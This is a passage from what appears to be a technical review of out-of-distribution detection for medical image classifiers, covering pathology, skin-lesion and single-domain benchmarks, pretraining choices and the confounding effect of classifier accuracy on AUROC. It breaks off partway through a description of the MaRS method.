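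Oh and colleagues left some types out of training and used images of those types as the OOD data. They made four splits of BreakHis, each without one benign and one malignant type, and three splits of NCT-CRC, each without three tissue types. Every type is OOD in exactly one split. They trained ten networks per split with different random seeds and averaged the results.

This design avoids two problems of earlier tests. A hidden tissue type is clearly a semantic shift, and it comes from the same collection as the training types, so a detector cannot identify it by a second hospital's scanner. The difficulty also varies: muscle and the connective tissue around a tumour are both fibrous and easy to confuse, while fat and empty background look unlike anything else in the collection. BreakHis still has one possible shortcut. Oh and colleagues describe a four-to-one split of samples, not of patients.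 If images of one patient ended up in both training and test data, the ID test images would resemble the training images more than the hidden tumours do, for reasons unrelated to tumour type.

The ResNet-50 classifiers started from random weights, ImageNet weights or one of three sets of pathology weights. Other researchers had trained the pathology weights on 19 million patches of tissue, one set each with MoCo, SwAV and Barlow Twins. These methods are self-supervised, so they need no labels.

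They also tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Its pretrained weights came either from training on ImageNet or from one of three models trained to match images with text. CLIP was trained on 400 million general images with captions, BiomedCLIP on 15 million images from biomedical articles, and QuiltNet on a million pathology images from Twitter and YouTube.

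The table gives classification accuracy on ID images and AUROCs for detecting the hidden types, all in percent. "Softmax" is the maximum softmax probability.

| Network and start | BreakHis accuracy | BreakHis softmax | BreakHis Mahalanobis | NCT-CRC accuracy | NCT-CRC softmax | NCT-CRC Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, scratch | 73.3 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 78.9 | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 43.8 | 64.9 | 48.9 | 93.8 | 84.7 | 76.5 |
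| ResNet-50, MoCo | 95.4 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 95.2 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 96.6 | 79.4 | 83.4 | 95.8 | 80.9 | 87.5 |
| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins | 94.9 | 72.8 | 80.8 | 96.2 | 81.8 | 87.8 |
| ViT-B/16, scratch | 43.3 | 53.3 | 58.9 | 76.9 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 95.1 | 68.6 | 77.4 | 97.2 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 56.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 93.9 | 71.3 | 78.8 |
| ViT-B/16, BiomedCLIP | 95.5 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 96.5 | 84.0 | 74.2 |
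| ViT-B/16, QuiltNet | 60.2 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 95.0 | 74.4 | 81.7 |

On NCT-CRC, every pretrained network detects the hidden tissue better than the same network trained from scratch. Whether pretraining on ImageNet or on pathology images works better depends on the detector. For the ResNet-50, ImageNet pretraining gives a higher AUROC with softmax (84.7%, against 80.9% for SwAV), while SwAV gives a higher AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance (87.5%, against 76.5% for ImageNet).

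On BreakHis, starting from ImageNet weights seems to have opposite effects on the two architectures. It lowers the ResNet-50's Mahalanobis AUROC from 61.6% to 48.9%, which is about chance, but raises the transformer's from 58.9% to 77.4%. According to the names of the weight files, though, the ResNet-50 was pretrained only on ImageNet-1K, while the transformer was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. The comparison also has a more serious problem.

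### A network that barely learned the task

The ImageNet ResNet-50 classified only 43.8% of the BreakHis test images correctly, compared with 73.3% for the network trained from scratch. A detector can't measure how far an image lies from the known tumour types if the network never learned to separate those types. The AUROC of 48.9% may therefore come from failed training rather than from anything harmful in the ImageNet features.

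The transformer's results have the same confound in the other direction. Starting from ImageNet weights raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 95.1%, so its better detection may reflect better classification. In the BreakHis results for single networks, accuracy is always either above 93% or below 74%. The more accurate networks have Mahalanobis AUROCs of 77% to 85%, and the less accurate ones 49% to 64%. The softmax results split the same way, with no overlap between the groups.

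Some effect of accuracy on AUROC is unavoidable. If a classifier gets a share a of the ID test images right, then

AUROC = a · A_right + (1 − a) · A_wrong

A_right is the AUROC for telling OOD images from correctly classified ID images, and A_wrong is the same for misclassified ones. Suppose two networks both have an A_right of 85%, and both have an A_wrong of 50% because their confidence is as low on their mistakes as on OOD images. If the first has an accuracy of 96% and the second 44%, their overall AUROCs are 83.6% and 65.4%. The second network scores 18 points lower, although both separate OOD images equally well from the images they classify correctly.

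Accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a network detects out-of-distribution images. On BreakHis, the failed ImageNet ResNet-50 is almost 30 points less accurate than the network trained from scratch, but its softmax AUROC is higher, at 64.9% against 57.9%. Starting from ImageNet weights therefore improved the softmax detector but made the other detector worse.

Oh and colleagues used the same training recipe, including the initial learning rate, for every start. Such a recipe can suit one set of weights but not another. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, show that this mismatch can be severe, although they measured only classification. They fine-tuned five architectures on chest CT, brain MRI and fracture X-rays, with identical training settings for every start. Besides ImageNet weights, they used RadImageNet and RadiologyNET weights, each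 learned from more than a million radiological images.

Starting from ImageNet weights gave the highest average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in 12 of the 15 pairings of architecture and task, and starting from RadiologyNET weights gave the highest in the other three. On brain MRI, one architecture started from RadImageNet weights failed in nine of ten runs, with an average F1 score of 26%, compared with 99% from ImageNet weights. On chest CT, another architecture started from random weights was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four classes. Weights learned on medical images can therefore train worse than weights learned on photographs, and a low score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the pretrained features were useless.

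### Comparing networks of equal accuracy

Comparing networks that classify equally well helps separate the effect of better features from that of better accuracy. Among the BreakHis transformers, those started from ImageNet and BiomedCLIP have similar accuracies, 95.1% and 95.5%. BiomedCLIP's AUROC is 5 points higher with the softmax detector, but the two are almost equal with the Mahalanobis distance. On NCT-CRC, the same two starting points give accuracies of 97.2% and 96.5%, and ImageNet's AUROC is 10 points higher with the Mahalanobis distance. In these comparisons, pretraining on biomedical images has no consistent advantage over pretraining on photographs.

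Architectures with similar accuracy can also differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution images. Oh and colleagues pretrained several architectures on about 272,000 labelled tissue patches from 32 types of cancer. After fine-tuning on NCT-CRC, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 95.4% and a Mahalanobis AUROC of 78.1%. ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network, had an accuracy of 96.0% and an AUROC of 92.8%. The features of the two networks must differ in ways that hardly affect classification.

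None of these pairs includes a network trained from scratch, because no such network in the study exceeded 79% accuracy. The results therefore only allow comparisons between pretrained starts, and can't show whether pretraining improves detection beyond its effect on accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to train the randomly started network until its accuracy matched the pretrained one's, or stop training the pretrained one early. Datasets as large as Raghu and colleagues' retinal photographs would suit the test better, since networks reach nearly the same diagnostic performance from either start. Researchers could also report A_right, which leaves out the images that each network misclassifies.

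Oh and colleagues conclude that pathology weights are the safer choice and recommend ImageNet weights only when pathology weights are unavailable. This is reasonable advice for the ResNet-50. In the transformer tests, however, QuiltNet, the only model pretrained mainly on pathology images, did worse than the ImageNet-pretrained model in every comparison in the table. Its accuracy on BreakHis was only 60.2%, so the confound applies here too. Oh and colleagues themselves call the benefit of pathology pretraining unpredictable.

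### Catching wrong answers on corrupted images

Oh and colleagues also tested covariate shift by adding blur, colour changes, digital artefacts and similar corruptions to the ID test images. Gutbrod and colleagues would want a detector to flag such images. Oh and colleagues argue that flagging all of them would penalise a classifier that still works, so they require a detector to flag only the corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong.

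They report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). In its usual form, it assumes that a pathologist corrects the classifier's answers one by one, starting with the most suspicious image. A graph shows the number of errors left after each correction, and A is the area under it:

PRR = (A_random − A_detector) / (A_random − A_perfect)

Suppose the classifier gets four of ten images wrong, and the detector ranks these first, third, fourth and sixth most suspicious. Moving down the ranking, the number of errors left starts at 4 and then goes 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 12. It would be 20 on average for a random order and 8 if all four errors came first. The PRR is (20 − 12)/(20 − 8), or 67%. A detector no better than random has a PRR of zero, and one that tends to rank correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones has a negative PRR.

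With the definition above, PRR always equals 2 · AUROC − 1, where the AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones. The two measures therefore respond to the classifier's accuracy in the same way, although Oh and colleagues chose PRR because they consider AUROC too sensitive to it. In the example, the detector orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of 83.3%. PRR has an advantage over the area under the precision–recall curve, which changes with the proportion of wrong answers.

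On corrupted NCT-CRC images, the softmax detector on the ResNet-50 has a PRR of 15.9% from scratch, 50.4% from ImageNet and 61.7% from SwAV. Accuracy on the corrupted images rises in the same order, from 53.1% to 73.5% and 81.8%. On BreakHis, the network started from ImageNet has a slightly higher PRR than the one trained from scratch, 21.5% against 18.8%, but its accuracy is only 28.9%, compared with 45.6%. A hospital would prefer the network trained from scratch, so PRR needs to be read together with accuracy.

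The best detector for unseen tissue is often poor at detecting wrong answers. With the ImageNet transformer on BreakHis, the Mahalanobis distance is better than the softmax score at detecting hidden tumour types (77.4% against 68.6%), but it is worse at detecting wrong answers (a PRR of 18.2% against 41.8%). Oh and colleagues suggest that unseen tissue shows up in the features, while mistakes between known classes show up near the output. They propose using ViM to detect unseen tissue and the softmax score to detect wrong answers, and found this pair about as good as an ensemble of four networks.

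### Random and ImageNet starts on eleven medical datasets

In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024) included networks started from random weights in comparisons at equal accuracy. They used eleven datasets of 64 × 64 pixel medical images, ranging from breast ultrasound to blood cells. On each dataset, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer with eight self-supervised methods, once from random weights and once from weights learned on ImageNet with labels. Most of these methods teach a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image.

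After this training, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its features to measure accuracy. They used the Mahalanobis distance to detect OOD images, which came from each of the other ten datasets in turn. Most of these tests are far-OOD, such as blood cells against chest X-rays, and are much easier than recognising a hidden tumour type. The hardest datasets were usually the three sets of abdominal CT slices, which come from the same scans and serve as OOD images for one another.

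The table gives the average AUROCs, in percent, for ten of the eleven training datasets.

| Training method | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Transformer, random | Transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 84.2 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 90.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 91.3 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| NNCLR | 93.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| VICReg | 88.6 | 88.4 | 93.7 | 86.9 |
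| DINO | 90.1 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| ReSSL | 88.9 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| SimCLR | 89.4 | 76.2 | 95.9 | 93.1 |

For the ResNet-50, ImageNet weights raised the average for four methods and lowered it for four. For the transformer, they lowered it for every method except DINO. The average over all eight methods fell from 89.6% to 88.5% for the ResNet-50 and from 94.1% to 92.4% for the transformer. ImageNet weights usually improved classification accuracy, but in the version published in 2025, Bundele and colleagues conclude that this benefit does not consistently extend to OOD detection.

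Small datasets are the main exception. The breast ultrasound set has only 546 training images, and there the ImageNet start improved the ResNet-50's detection with all eight methods, raising the average from about 73% to 96%. On the other nine datasets in the table, the average fell from about 91% to 88%. The breast ultrasound result also explains why MoCo v3 has a higher average with ImageNet weights, although Bundele and colleagues say it tends to do better with random weights on the ResNet-50. With the ImageNet start, its AUROC fell on most datasets but rose from 56.8% to 99.6% on breast ultrasound.

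One of the eleven datasets consists of images from NCT-CRC, the collection that Oh and colleagues used. On this dataset, the random and ImageNet versions of the ResNet-50 differ in accuracy by at most about two points, so accuracy is barely a confound. Starting from ImageNet weights changed the detection AUROC by less than one point for five of the eight methods and lowered it by 8 to 11 points for the other three. This comparison does not show the large gain that Oh and colleagues found. But its OOD images come from other kinds of medical imaging rather than hidden tissue types, and self-supervised training may make the starting weights less important.

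Accuracy and detection can move in opposite directions. On children's chest X-rays, starting from ImageNet raised the accuracy of the SimCLR ResNet-50 from 88.8% to 94.8% but lowered its detection AUROC from 99.8% to 58.0%. On images of kidney tissue, the accuracy of the DINO network stayed at 59.4%, but its AUROC fell from 99.8% to 65.0%. A linear classifier uses only the few directions in the features that separate its classes, while the Mahalanobis distance uses all of them, so a change in the other directions can make detection much worse without affecting accuracy. The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated self-supervised training runs, so an unlucky run could also explain a single extreme value.

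The photographs themselves don't seem to cause these two failures. For four of the methods, Bundele and colleagues also tried ImageNet weights learned without labels. This raised the ResNet-50's AUROC by 30 points with SimCLR on the chest X-rays and by 35 points with DINO on the kidney tissue. On breast ultrasound, it lowered DINO's AUROC by 40 points.

The choice of medical training images also affected accuracy and detection differently. When Bundele and colleagues combined the three abdominal CT sets and trained from random weights, accuracy improved but detection usually got worse. When they combined two of the CT sets with chest X-rays and colon tissue, accuracy did not improve significantly, but detection improved on most pairs of datasets. Some of the "OOD" images in this second experiment came from datasets that the network had trained on, such as colon tissue when CT was the in-distribution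 set. Training on one kind of image may therefore make it easier to distinguish from other kinds, even when the detector treats it as OOD.

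## Unseen skin conditions and pretraining on larger datasets

Oh and colleagues withheld a few tissue types from their pathology classifiers, but dermatologists see hundreds of conditions, most of them rare. A team at Google studied this long tail in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021). Their system diagnoses the common conditions and must flag the rare ones, including those it has never seen. Two team members, Guha Roy and Ren, explain in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2022) that each rare condition has too few cases for a classifier to learn it reliably as a separate class. Together, however, rare conditions made up about 20% of the cases in an earlier dermatology study.

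The Google team used 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as the in-distribution classes, which they call inliers. The other 199 conditions, some with only one case, were outliers. A case consists of one to six photographs.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Inlier cases | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Outlier conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
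| Outlier cases | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

The inlier conditions are the same in all three sets, but each outlier condition appears in only one. The system therefore doesn't see the 65 outlier conditions in the test set during training or tuning. They are near-OOD because every image shows a skin condition.

### The hierarchical outlier detection loss

A simple way to use the rare training cases is to put them all in one extra class, called a reject bucket. The network then has 27 outputs, and one of them has to cover 68 conditions that may look nothing like each other. The hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss gives each of the 68 its own output, which makes 94 in total. It works as follows:

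1. The softmax function turns the 94 logits into probabilities.
2. The fine-grained loss is the negative log of the probability given to the correct condition, as in ordinary classification.
3. The probabilities of all outlier conditions add up to p_out, and those of the inliers add up to p_in = 1 − p_out. The coarse loss is −log p_out for an outlier case and −log p_in for an inlier case.
4. Training minimises the sum of the two, with a weight λ on the coarse part:

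L = L_fine + λ · L_coarse

5. For a new case, p_out is the detector score.

Take a classifier with three inlier classes (eczema, acne and psoriasis) and two outlier classes (rare diseases A and B). The table shows two possible predictions, in percent, for a training case of disease A:

| | Eczema | Acne | Psoriasis | A | B | p_out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 40 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
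| Second prediction | 20 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 35 | 60 |

The fine-grained loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 for both predictions, although the first favours eczema and the second favours another rare disease. The second mistake matters less for detection, because the system should flag the case whether it is A or B. The coarse loss is lower for the second prediction (−ln 0.60 = 0.51) than for the first (−ln 0.40 = 0.92). With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 1.48 for the first and 1.44 for the second.

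The derivative of the fine-grained loss with respect to a wrong class's logit is proportional to that class's probability, and training pushes the logit down accordingly. For an outlier case, adding the coarse loss multiplies this derivative by 1 + λ for inlier classes and by 1 − λ · p_in / p_out for the wrong outlier classes. In the first prediction, the downward push is therefore 10% stronger for eczema and 15% weaker for disease B than with the fine-grained loss alone.

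The network has no output for a disease that was absent from its training data. Suppose it gives such a case 35% for eczema, 5% each for acne and psoriasis, 30% for rare disease A and 25% for rare disease B. Eczema has the highest single probability, but p_out, the sum for A and B, is 55%. The sum can therefore flag a new disease that partly resembles several known rare ones.

Guha Roy and Ren report that the joint loss also worked better than first deciding between inlier and outlier and then naming the condition. They suggest that the first decision was a bottleneck for the second.

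### Four kinds of pretraining

The team trained a wide residual network, ResNet-101x3, from four sets of pretrained weights. The first came from ImageNet. The second, BiT-L, came from about 300 million labelled web images. SimCLR and MICLe are self-supervised: SimCLR learns to match altered copies of the same image, while MICLe also learns to match different photographs of the same patient's condition. The AUROCs for flagging unseen conditions, in percent, are:

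| Pretraining | Reject bucket | HOD loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.7 | 77.0 | 2.3 |
| BiT-L | 75.6 | 79.4 | 3.8 |
| SimCLR | 75.2 | 77.2 | 2.0 |
| MICLe | 76.7 | 78.8 | 2.1 |

All three alternatives did better than ImageNet, but by at most 2.4 points. Changing the loss made about as much difference, and the ImageNet network with HOD slightly outperformed the MICLe network with a reject bucket. The best pretraining also depended on the loss, with MICLe best for the reject bucket and BiT-L best for HOD, just as it depended on the detector in the pathology comparison. None of the four networks started from random weights, so we can't tell from the table how much pretraining helps overall. We also can't isolate the effect of dataset size, because BiT-L and ImageNet differ in the content and labels of their images as well as the number.

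In dermatology, the case for self-supervised pretraining is stronger for diagnostic accuracy than for out-of-distribution detection. *ADAPT* (2026), which continues self-supervised training from ImageNet weights on unlabelled skin images, cites earlier work in which self-supervised pretraining on medical images beat supervised ImageNet weights at classifying skin conditions. *An Evaluation of Self-Supervised Pre-Training for Skin-Lesion Analysis* (Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues, 2021) compared three self-supervised methods with a strong supervised baseline on five test sets, some of them out of distribution. Self-supervision was competitive in accuracy and gave more stable results, especially with fewer than 1,500 training images. In these tests, the classifier had to diagnose the unfamiliar images, not flag them. In detection with the HOD loss, SimCLR's advantage over ImageNet pretraining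 was only 0.2 points.

### Ensembles and the cost of mistakes

The Google team built a "diverse ensemble" from networks with different pretraining and different losses, some with HOD and some with a reject bucket. According to Guha Roy and Ren, it was better at both detecting outliers and diagnosing inliers than an ordinary deep ensemble, whose networks differ only in their random initialization. A likely reason is that networks with different pretraining make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions cancels more of them.

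To estimate the effect of errors on users' trust, the team gave each type a cost:

| | System gives a diagnosis | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier case | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Outlier case | 1 | 0 |

An unnecessary abstention costs less because it tells the user to seek more guidance. These costs imply a rule for when to abstain. Let q be the probability that a case is an outlier, and let a be the probability that the system's diagnosis is right if it is an inlier. A diagnosis then costs 1 − a(1 − q) on average, and an abstention costs 0.5(1 − q). Abstaining is cheaper when

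q > 1 − 1 / (a + 0.5)

A classifier that never confuses two inliers should abstain once q exceeds one third. This threshold falls to about 23% at a = 80%. The rule requires probabilities that match the true frequencies, which a good AUROC doesn't guarantee.

The team's system had a lower cost than the reject-bucket baseline at every threshold they tested. The size of the reduction is harder to generalize to a clinic, because outliers make up 44% of the test cases, more than twice the 20% in the earlier study. On this test set, a system that refused every case would have a cost of 0.28 per case, while one that never abstained and diagnosed every inlier correctly would have a cost of 0.44. With 20% outliers, refusing every case would have the higher cost, at 0.40 compared with 0.20. The matrix also assigns the same cost to missing a dangerous disease as to missing a harmless one. Guha Roy and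 Ren describe the costs as simplifications.

### Detection without labelled rare diseases

HOD assumes that developers have labelled cases of some rare diseases and that other rare diseases look more like these than like the common conditions. A rare disease that closely resembles eczema can still get a high eczema probability. Labelling the rare cases also takes a lot of work, since someone has to diagnose each one correctly before training starts.

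In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 without any outliers. They trained on ISIC 2019, a collection of images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and held out two diseases, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, as unseen conditions. To test a shift in how images are collected, they used SD-198, a set of photographs taken with cameras and phones.

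Subset scanning looks for a group of nodes in the network with unusual activations:

1. For each node, it finds the share of known images with an activation at least as high as the new image's. This share is a p-value, and a small one means that the activation is unusually high.
2. It sorts the nodes in a layer by p-value and scores how far the smallest ones depart from chance. In a layer of 100 nodes, about five should have p-values below 5%, so finding 20 would be suspicious.
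3. It keeps the highest-scoring group. Thanks to the sorting, it has to check only as many groups as there are nodes, not every possible combination.

Kim and colleagues also altered the images before some of the scans. ODIN's usual perturbation is tuned to help the softmax score, but they chose a much stronger one that reduced the softmax score to an AUROC of 50%. They found this setting with the help of OOD images, so their best method used some outlier information, though not in training. The AUROCs, in percent, are:

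| Detector | Camera and phone photographs | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.4 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| ODIN | 74.5 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Scan of the softmax layer | 68.2 | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Scan of the first layer, strong perturbation | 85.4 | 47.6 | 39.8 |
| Scan of all layers, strong perturbation | 91.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 |

The detector that best identified photographs from other devices did worse than chance on both unseen diseases, and none of the more elaborate methods beat the plain softmax score on these diseases. The early layers seem to respond to the camera, as they did to the scanner in Gutbrod and colleagues' tissue images. SD-198 also covers 198 conditions, so differences in disease may account for part of the 91.0%.

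Kim and colleagues also split the OOD images by skin tone. Most of their detectors gave higher AUROCs for dark skin, which the researchers suggest may be because the training images show so little of it. For the two unseen diseases, the figures for dark skin are based on only ten and nine images. A high AUROC also isn't necessarily good for patients, because a detector that reacts to dark skin itself will also flag dark-skinned patients who have conditions the classifier was trained on. To check for this, the researchers would have had to split the in-distribution images by skin tone as well.

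### Substitutes for rare diseases, and results from 2025 and 2026

Developers who lack labelled images of rare diseases can train a detector on other outliers. Training on ImageNet photographs helped Wollek and colleagues reject images of knees and hands. Anudeep and Sundaresan also used ImageNet photographs as outliers when they trained a skin-lesion detector on ISIC 2019. Their detector separated everyday photographs from the known lesions perfectly and smartphone pictures of lesions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98.8%. For lesion types held out of training, the AUROC was 54.0%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known lesions, the detector also accepted 94.7% of the unseen ones.

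The result for unseen lesions needs some caution, because the paper lists melanoma as both a known and a held-out class. Squamous cell carcinoma is the only one of the eight ISIC categories missing from both lists, so listing melanoma twice is probably a mistake. If melanoma was in both groups, the test has the same flaw that Balachandran found in scanned documents. Anudeep and Sundaresan also left HOD out of their comparison in favour of newer methods, so they did not compare photographs with labelled rare diseases on the same images.

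Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made artificial outliers from images of known conditions. They started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and divided each image into patches at several scales. They used patches at the edge of a lesion as outliers because these look more like disease than clear skin does. They trained the network to give low-confidence predictions on these patches, then used the maximum softmax probability as the detection score.

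The detector was trained on 40 conditions from SD-198 and tested on the other 158. Its AUROC was 73.3%, compared with 70.7% for ViM on a fine-tuned vision transformer. At a threshold that accepted 95% of images of known conditions, it also accepted 74.5% of images of unseen ones. In a simpler version of the network, adding background patches as outliers lowered the AUROC from 70.3% to 65.8%, while adding edge patches lowered it only to 69.7%. Edge patches improved on training without outliers only when the network also combined information across scales.

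ISIC 2019 shows how much such results depend on the hidden classes:

| Study | Hidden lesion types | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, softmax | Dermatofibroma | 80.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, softmax | Vascular lesions | 73.2 |
| Lai and colleagues | Two carcinomas, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis | 85.8 |
| Anudeep and Sundaresan | Moles and one other type | 54.0 |

The networks and training sets also differ, but moles are particularly hard to detect when left out of training because they can look very similar to melanoma, which remains among the known classes. *MaRS* (2026) tests a newer score on skin images, a residual form of the Mahalanobis distance.

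The official ISIC 2019 test set contains an "unknown" category that is absent from the training data. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, it accounts for 2,047 of the 8,238 images, or about a quarter. Classifier studies can leave these images out. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, for example, tests only on the remaining 6,191 because its system was designed for the eight known categories.

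## Frozen or fine-tuned: what happens to pretrained features

The dermatology networks were all pretrained and then fine-tuned on skin images. Fine-tuning adapts the features to the diagnosis, but it may also erase features that a detector needs. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that this loss is inevitable when every training image comes from a single domain, such as chest X-rays. Freezing the network would avoid the loss.

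### The argument for domain feature collapse

A classifier of chest diseases never has to distinguish a chest X-ray from a photograph of a dog, because all its training images are chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They split an image x into domain features x_d, which identify it as a chest X-ray, and class features x_y, which determine its label y. z denotes the network's own features.

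The theorem uses two quantities from information theory, both measured here in bits. The entropy H(z) is the uncertainty about z. The mutual information I(z; y) is how much knowing z reduces the uncertainty about y. If I(x_d; z) is zero, the network's features contain no information about the domain features.

Yang and colleagues assume that training minimises the information bottleneck loss:

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

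The first term penalises features that retain a lot of the image, the second rewards features that predict the label, and β sets the balance. The result follows in four steps:

1. The network computes z from x without any randomness, so I(x; z) equals H(z).
2. I(z; y) is the same for all features that keep everything the image reveals about the label. Among these, the loss is lowest for the features with the smallest entropy.
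3. The domain features are independent of the class features, so they don't help to predict the label. Any information about them adds to the entropy:

H(z) ≥ H(y) + I(x_d; z)

4. Features that record only the label have an entropy of H(y), the smallest possible. To match this minimum, other features must also have I(x_d; z) = 0.

If two diseases are equally common, recording the label takes one bit. Features that also record an unrelated yes-or-no property of the X-ray take two bits. With β = 2, the extra bit raises the loss from −1 to 0 without making the label easier to predict.

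These assumptions hold only partly in practice. Ordinary training minimises classification error rather than this loss, and Yang and colleagues concede that real networks may not compress their features fully. Domain and class features aren't always independent either. If a hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray its sickest patients, traces of that machine in the images help predict disease, so training can preserve them.

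Full compression would also make unseen diseases undetectable. If z contained only the label, an X-ray of an unseen disease would have the same features as an X-ray of a known one. In the experiments below, fine-tuning made unseen classes easier to detect, so the networks must have kept more than the label.

The theorem also does not determine how the network responds to images from other domains, because it applies only to information measured over the training images. Suppose the background brightness x_d of the training images varies between 0 and 1, and the network computes z = x_y · max(1, x_d). For every training image, z equals x_y and contains no information about brightness. But for an image with a brightness of 10, z equals 10x_y, which a distance-based detector could flag.

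For partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which links information to errors. If half of the images come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, any detector that uses z has an error rate e that satisfies

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I

where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), and I is the information in z about which half an image belongs to. With only 0.1 bits of information, even the best detector is wrong at least 32% of the time.

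### Frozen and fine-tuned networks on eleven datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on eleven single-domain datasets. Two are medical (colon tissue and kidney tissue), and the others range from satellite images to butterflies. For each dataset, they withheld a random third of the classes as same-domain OOD images, and repeated this with five different choices. The other-domain OOD images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, ordinary photographs and chest X-rays.

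The frozen network was DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a large collection of images. The tests also included fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 and of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR@95, which is the percentage of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. This definition follows the OpenOOD convention.

| Network | Detector | Same-domain OOD | Other-domain OOD |
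|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 62.5 | 18.5 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Maximum softmax probability | 65.4 | 43.0 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Maximum softmax probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |

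With nearest neighbours as the detector, fine-tuning DINOv2 raises the other-domain rate from 0.9% to 25.4%. It also lowers the same-domain rate from 79.7% to 61.9%, so the network becomes better at detecting unseen classes. Both same-domain rates are still poor, since random guessing would give 95%. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 with softmax has an other-domain rate of 38.9%, but it differs from the frozen DINOv2 with nearest neighbours in both network and detector, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

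Much of the domain information survives fine-tuning. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance catches 95% of other-domain images while wrongly flagging 16.2% of ID images, an average error of 10.6%. By Fano's inequality, the features must contain at least 0.51 bits of information about the domain, where perfect separation of the two groups requires one bit. The softmax result on the same network gives a lower bound of only 0.24 bits, because a poor detector can leave information unused. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that I(x_d; z) is zero.

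On colon tissue, fine-tuning DINOv2 cut the same-domain rate with nearest neighbours from 67.4% to 31.2% and raised the other-domain rate only from 0.0% to 1.6%, which doesn't fit a general collapse. The ResNet-50 lost more, with an other-domain rate of 13.2% for nearest neighbours and 53.0% for softmax. The 53.0% is the average over eight OOD sets, although the abstract gives it as the result for handwritten digits. The rate for digits is 38.2%, and the rate for chest X-rays, the only other medical images among the eight, is 3.3%.

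The training settings may explain part of the difference between the two networks. The ResNet-50 trained on 64 × 64 pixel images for 300 epochs from a high initial learning rate, which can overwrite much of what a network learned in pretraining. DINOv2 trained on larger images for 75 epochs at a far lower rate. The amount of collapse may therefore depend on how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

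As a remedy, Yang and colleagues use both kinds of features:

1. The frozen DINOv2 computes the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest training image.
2. If the distance exceeds the 99th percentile for training images, the system rejects the image as coming from another domain.
3. An ordinary detector on the fine-tuned network scores the remaining images, to find unseen classes.

When the last step uses nearest neighbours, the filter lowers the fine-tuned DINOv2's other-domain rate from 25.4% to 3.2%, but raises its same-domain rate from 61.9% to 65.2%. The filter also rejects about 1% of ordinary images before they reach the second detector. It works poorly when the training set is varied. One collection of rock photographs, which includes a marble countertop, raised the distance threshold so much that the ResNet-50's other-domain rate stayed at 52.5%. The averages in the table exclude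 this dataset.

### MaRS: weighting what an autoencoder can't rebuild

A detector can also work on frozen features alone. *MaRS*, which introduced the residual score mentioned for skin images, uses a small vision transformer without fine-tuning it. The method has four steps:

1. The frozen transformer turns each image into a vector z of 384 features.
2. An autoencoder, trained only on the features of ID images, compresses z to 128 numbers and rebuilds it as ẑ.
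3. The residual is r = z − ẑ.
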